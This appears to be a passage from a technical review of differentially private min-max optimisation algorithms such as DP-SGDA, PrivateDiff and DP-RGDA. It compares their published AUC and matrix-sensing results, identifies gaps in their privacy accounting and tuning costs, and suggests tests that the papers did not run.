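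For the Kullback-Leibler penalty, a second algorithm, DP Recursive-SPIDER, achieves the same rate without c. The gradient of F is λ∇g/g, where g is the average of exp(ℓ(x; zᵢ)/λ). The algorithm keeps noisy running estimates of g and ∇g, and updates the estimate of g from a single record at each step. An error in the estimate of g changes the length of the step in x but not its direction. DP Recursive-SPIDER clips each record's contribution separately, while the printed versions of DP Double-SPIDER and DP-RGDA clip only the batch average and so rely on the assumed gradient bounds for privacy.

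Xu, Ding and colleagues assume that the derivative of ψ* changes at a bounded rate. By convex duality, ψ then has a minimum amount of curvature over the relevant range, so the penalty makes the objective strongly concave in p there, just as −μy²/2 does for the loss xy. They nevertheless describe their problem as nonconvex-concave, in contrast to earlier work on strongly concave losses. Their result does not cover the unpenalised problem, λ = 0.

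Making λ very small does not avoid this problem. With the Kullback-Leibler penalty, F can be below the largest loss by as much as λ log n. If losses lie between 0 and U, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1U for 60,000 records requires λ to be at most about 0.009U. At λ = 0.009U, the largest weight can be e^(U/λ), or about 10⁴⁸, times the smallest, and the constant in the bound for DP Double-SPIDER grows in proportion to this ratio.

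The constants are large even for moderate penalties. In the running example with δ = 1/n², including the logarithms reduces the prescribed run to 16 steps. The bound is then at least 440 times G, the maximum possible length of the gradient. The bound falls below G only when there are about 1.5 billion records or more.

The reformulation works because the objective is linear in the weights apart from a penalty that applies to each weight separately. A GAN's loss does not have this form, because the discriminator's parameters enter it through a neural network and affect the loss on every record. This duality therefore cannot remove the maximisation in a GAN.

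## What the experiments measured

Most experiments with DP-SGDA train a classifier to maximise AUC. This makes the loss strongly concave in the maximising variable and the test score easy to interpret. AUC scores below are percentages, so a random ranking would score about 50.

### DP-SGDA and noisy extragradient

Yang and colleagues used three public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 of clothing, and ijcnn1 has 39,992 training records with 22 features each. To get two classes, they randomly split the ten digits into two groups of five, and did the same with the ten types of clothing. They trained a linear scorer and a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, using batches of 64, and averaged the scores over five random seeds. For the linear scorer, they also ran Boob and Guzmán's noisy extragradient method. The table shows test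 scores for δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Dataset | Model and method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 10 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | Linear, extragradient | 90.11 | 90.35 | 90.36 | 92.19 |
| ijcnn1 | Linear, DP-SGDA | 91.11 | 91.36 | 91.39 | 92.45 |
| ijcnn1 | Network, DP-SGDA | 92.76 | 95.84 | 96.30 | 96.61 |
| MNIST | Linear, extragradient | 91.25 | 91.32 | 91.33 | 93.31 |
| MNIST | Linear, DP-SGDA | 91.86 | 92.06 | 92.08 | 93.35 |
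| MNIST | Network, DP-SGDA | 97.88 | 98.66 | 98.75 | 99.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear, extragradient | 95.45 | 95.53 | 95.54 | 96.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear, DP-SGDA | 95.47 | 95.82 | 95.85 | 96.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network, DP-SGDA | 95.69 | 96.99 | 97.21 | 98.02 |

With privacy noise, DP-SGDA scores slightly higher than extragradient on every dataset. Yang and colleagues attribute this to DP-SGDA's separate noise levels for x and y. The extragradient method uses one level for both, which is more than y needs because y is a single number with small gradients.

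The difference between the two methods grows with ε, from 0.61 to 0.75 points on MNIST and from 0.02 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. If the extra noise were the main cause, the difference would shrink, because both methods need less noise as ε grows. Training time is a likelier cause. The private linear runs lasted only 15 passes over the data, and extragradient needs two gradients for every step. In the noise-free runs, which lasted at least 100 passes, the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other.

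Short training probably also explains most of the performance that the linear scorer appears to lose to privacy. Going from ε = 0.5 to ε = 0.1 multiplies the noise by four or five but lowers DP-SGDA's result on MNIST by only 0.2 points. Removing the noise at ε = 0.5 should therefore gain less than 0.1 points, yet the noise-free run scores 1.3 points higher. That run used more than six times as many passes and a step size of 11 instead of 5.

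The network does better than the linear scorer at every ε, although its loss is not guaranteed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Its smallest advantage is 0.2 points, on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1.

At ε = 1, adding hidden units lowered the private scores on all three datasets but raised the noise-free scores. Yang and colleagues explain that more units make the gradients longer, so each update needs more noise. The noise vector also gets longer because it has more coordinates. Batch size mattered too, mostly when batches were small.

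### PrivateDiff and DP-SGDA

Zhang and colleagues compared DP-SGDA with PrivateDiff, which adds noise to changes in the gradient. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used a network with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. They also made unbalanced versions, with an imbalance ratio of 0.1 in the training data and classes of equal size in the test data. For CIFAR-10, they privately fine-tuned a ResNet-20, a small image network already trained on the related CIFAR-100 dataset.

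| Dataset | No noise | DP-SGDA, ε = 0.5 | PrivateDiff, ε = 0.5 | DP-SGDA, ε = 10 | PrivateDiff, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 | 88.4 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 96.6 |
| Unbalanced MNIST | 95.9 | 77.4 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 95.0 |
| Unbalanced Fashion-MNIST | 95.7 | 84.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.7 | 55.9 | 93.8 | 55.9 | 96.5 |
| Unbalanced CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 53.2 | 87.8 | 55.1 | 92.9 |

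PrivateDiff scores higher than the other algorithm in every private comparison. Without noise, the two score within 0.1 points of each other, so the difference comes from how each one behaves under privacy. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, PrivateDiff's lead is largest at ε = 0.5, where it is larger on the unbalanced versions than on the balanced ones. On CIFAR-10, the lead is between 35 and 41 points in every comparison in the table.

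Noise alone does not explain all of DP-SGDA's results. On CIFAR-10, its score is the same at ε = 0.5 and ε = 10, and close to that of a random ranking at both. If noise were ruining the training at ε = 0.5, it should do less damage at ε = 10, where less noise is added. On MNIST, DP-SGDA scores 95.4 at ε = 5 and 95.3 at ε = 10. An unsuitable step size or clipping limit could produce this pattern, and a better setting might raise the scores considerably. The paper does not report how many seeds were used for each score.

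The same paper includes a GAN trained on MNIST and three reinforcement-learning tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and playing Pong), but reports only learning curves for them. The GAN curves plot an estimate of the distance between real and synthetic images, and PrivateDiff's curve is smoother than DP-SGDA's. The smoother curve is weak evidence of better images because the estimate comes from the discriminator. If the discriminator gives every image the same score, the estimate is zero whatever the images look like. *DPImageBench* avoided this problem by training classifiers on the synthetic images.

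In the reinforcement-learning tasks, each algorithm trains a network with 50 hidden units to predict future rewards. PrivateDiff's loss falls quickly to near zero and stays there, while DP-SGDA's fluctuates and does not converge.

### Two scores for the same algorithm

DP-SGDA scores 98.7 on MNIST with ε = 0.5 in the 2022 paper and 88.4 in the 2025 paper, but the two papers' settings differ in almost every respect.

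| | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGDA score, ε = 0.5 | 98.7 | 88.4 |
| Score without noise | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Hidden layers | 256 units | 256 and 128 units |
| Batch size | 64 | 2,048 |
| Passes over the data | 10 | 80 |
| Steps | about 9,400 | about 2,300 |
| Gradient limit | Longest gradient in a noise-free run | Clipping at 1 |
| δ | 10⁻⁶ | n^(−1.1), about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
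| Classes | Random groups of five digits | Random groups |
| Step sizes | 100 for x, 210 for y | Chosen from 0.02, 0.2 and 2 |
| Random seeds | 5 | Not stated |

Several of these differences can explain little of the gap. The smaller δ in the 2022 paper requires more noise, so it should have lowered the score. Some of the 126 ways to split ten digits into two groups of five are harder to learn than others, but the noise-free scores differ by only half a point. The second hidden layer increases the number of weights from about 201,000 to about 234,000, which increases the norm of the noise vector by only 8%. In theory, larger batches should help or make no difference.

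The remaining possibilities are the gradient limit, the step sizes and the length of training. The 2025 grid has tenfold gaps between step sizes, so it could easily miss a good one. The 2022 runs may also have added too little noise for their stated ε, because their gradient limit came from a noise-free run.

PrivateDiff beat DP-SGDA by 7.7 points at ε = 0.5, but the two papers' scores for DP-SGDA differ by more than that, 10.3 points. PrivateDiff's score of 96.1 is also below the 98.7 that DP-SGDA achieved in the 2022 paper. DP-SGDA scored 0.9 points below the noise-free score in the 2022 paper, and PrivateDiff scored 2.9 points below the one in its 2025 paper. On Fashion-MNIST, the gaps were 1.0 for DP-SGDA and 0.9 for PrivateDiff. PrivateDiff clearly beat the DP-SGDA runs in its own paper, but a better-tuned DP-SGDA might match it.

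The two methods may also not have been equally private. The noise formulas in the 2025 paper contain a factor of 8 for DP-SGDA and 4 for PrivateDiff, although PrivateDiff's privacy proof requires twice as much noise as its formula gives. In the AUC experiments, PrivateDiff recomputed its full gradient every second round, which by itself reduces the noise in those gradients by 29%. If the code followed the printed formulas, the total reduction was 65%, mostly because of the unjustified factor of 4. PrivateDiff also updates y without noise, and its privacy proof does not account for the resulting leak.

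The experiments also used settings far from those in the accuracy theorem. PrivateDiff took three ascent steps in y per round, but the theory requires more than 2,500κ² for the noise added to a gradient change to be smaller than the noise added to a whole gradient. The experiments therefore do not test the mechanism behind the improved rate.

The δ in these experiments is also large. For 60,000 records, n^(−1.1) is a third of 1/n, when it should be far below 1/n.

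### The privacy cost of choosing G

Yang and colleagues set G_x and G_y to the largest gradient norms they observed in a training run without noise, which weakens the guarantee.

First, G depends on the confidential data. Suppose one record has a gradient of length 10 and all the others stay below 2. The algorithm adds five times as much noise with that record as without it. An attacker who knew all the other records could simulate training at both noise levels and see which fits the released weights. With 200,000 noisy weights, the difference would be easy to detect, and the stated ε does not account for this leak.

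Second, the noisy run visits different weights from the noise-free run, and gradients can be larger there. If a record's gradient has norm 3G, that record has three times the influence that the noise is scaled to hide. The 2022 algorithm has no clipping step to limit this influence.

Clipping every gradient at G solves the second problem. To solve the first, the limit must be a fixed constant or come from public data or a private estimate. One such estimate is a noisy histogram of gradient lengths at the starting weights. Replacing a record lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so the sensitivity is √2. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Steinke's simple condition then gives noise of about 75 per count, or 0.12% of 60,000 records. That is accurate enough to find a limit that covers, say, 90% of the gradients. If the total ε is 0.5, this leaves 0.4 for training, which would then need 25%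 more noise.

The 2022 code also uses exact counts of the positive and negative records in every gradient. Adding noise to the counts would fix this with similarly little effect on the results, because an error of 50 or 100 records hardly matters when each class has about 30,000.

### The privacy cost of tuning

Zhang and colleagues chose the step sizes for x and y from three values each, so trying all nine pairs means training on the same records nine times. Nine runs at ε = 0.5 have a total ε of 4.5 by addition. To keep the total at 0.5, each run would need three times as much noise, by the square-root rule for repeated Gaussian releases. Comparing the nine models on confidential records adds further privacy loss. Publishing only the selected model does not remove these losses, because the selection depends on all the runs.

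Tuning on a similar public dataset avoids the problem. Another option is to make the number of runs random. After each run with a randomly chosen pair of step sizes, the algorithm stops with a fixed probability γ, then releases only the model with the highest score. If each run, including its score, is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the whole procedure has a privacy parameter of at most 3ε, however many runs it takes. To see why, let p be the probability density of a given model and score in one run, and let q be the probability that one run scores higher. If ties have probability zero, summing over the possible numbers of runs gives a density for the released model of

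γp / (γ + (1 − γ)q)².

Replacing one record changes p and q each by a factor of at most e^ε. The squared denominator therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which gives a combined bound of e^(3ε). For runs at ε = 0.5, the total is 1.5, compared with 4.5 for the full grid. Gaussian noise has a positive δ, so DP-SGDA needs a more careful version of the argument.

Neither paper includes the privacy loss from tuning in its reported ε. The step sizes in the 2022 paper, such as 210 for y and 100 for x, look tuned.

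### DP-RGDA on matrix sensing

Xu and colleagues tested DP-RGDA, their algorithm for finding second-order stationary points, on one synthetic problem: recovering a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 from 400 noisy linear measurements. The minimising variable contains the matrix's two factors, which have 120 entries together, and y has one coordinate per measurement. Maximising over y gives half the average squared error, so Φ has a simple formula. The results come from a single run with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

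| Algorithm | Φ | Gradient norm | Smallest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivateDiff | 0.65 | 0.33 | −0.044 |
| DP-RGDA | 0.91 | 0.43 | −0.049 |
| Ada-DP-SPIDER | 8.08 | 2.28 | −0.144 |
| Sto-SPIDER | 13.70 | 3.45 | −0.219 |

PrivateDiff does better than DP-RGDA on all three measures, including curvature, although it has no step for escaping points with downward curvature. Xu and colleagues call the two methods' curvatures comparable and note that DP-RGDA's theory covers such points in general. DP-RGDA queries the data more often, so it has to add more noise to each gradient. If Xu and colleagues ran PrivateDiff as published, it also benefited from updating y without noise. Each coordinate of y here tracks the error on a single record, so leaving out the noise matters more than it does in AUC maximisation.

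The other two algorithms minimise Φ directly, which should be easier. But their step sizes were 0.005 and 0.02, compared with 0.2 for x in DP-RGDA, and this could account for much of their poor performance.

None of the four comes close to solving the problem. The true matrix has a Φ of about 0.00005. Under suitable conditions, every local minimum in matrix sensing is global, so a run that ends with Φ at 0.65 or 0.91 has not found even a local minimum to any useful accuracy.

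### Independent evidence

Meng Ding and Di Wang co-wrote both the PrivateDiff paper and the paper that reports the matrix-sensing run, so that run is not an independent test of PrivateDiff. A different group ran the 2025 AUC experiments, but it changed too many settings from the 2022 experiments for the results to count as a replication.

*Enhancing Privacy in Decentralized Min-Max Optimization* (2025) includes a baseline called DP-SGDA, with the data spread over several machines. It scores between 57 and 78, compared with about 80 for SGDA without privacy. The paper's own private algorithm, DPMixSGD, scores between 90 and 94, but DM-HSGD, whose scores do not change with the privacy settings, also reaches about 94. Much of the difference between the two private algorithms may therefore come from SGDA being a weak optimiser on this task, rather than from how DP-SGDA handles noise.

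### Predictions without a test

The theory's main predictions concern the number of records n and the dimension d, but no experiment in these papers varies n. A simple test would be to train on 3,750 of the MNIST images and then on all 60,000. With sixteen times as many records, the bound on the gradient norm falls by a factor of 4 for DP-SGDA and 6.3 for PrivateDiff. Yang and colleagues varied d by changing the width of the network, but this also changed the length of the gradients, which the theory assumes is constant. They describe the rise in AUC with ε as confirming their theorems, but any theory in which noise reduces accuracy predicts such a rise, so the rise does not test the predicted rate.

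The largest model, the GAN's generator, had about 1.5 million weights, and the classifiers had fewer than 300,000. Current language models have thousands of times as many weights, which would make the noise vector much longer.

The experiments also did not test privacy. A simple check would be to train many models with and without a particular record and measure how often an attacker can tell which models were trained on it. This can expose a false guarantee, though it cannot prove that an algorithm is private. The check would be especially useful for PrivateDiff, whose privacy proof has a gap, and for the 2022 runs, which did not clip their gradients.
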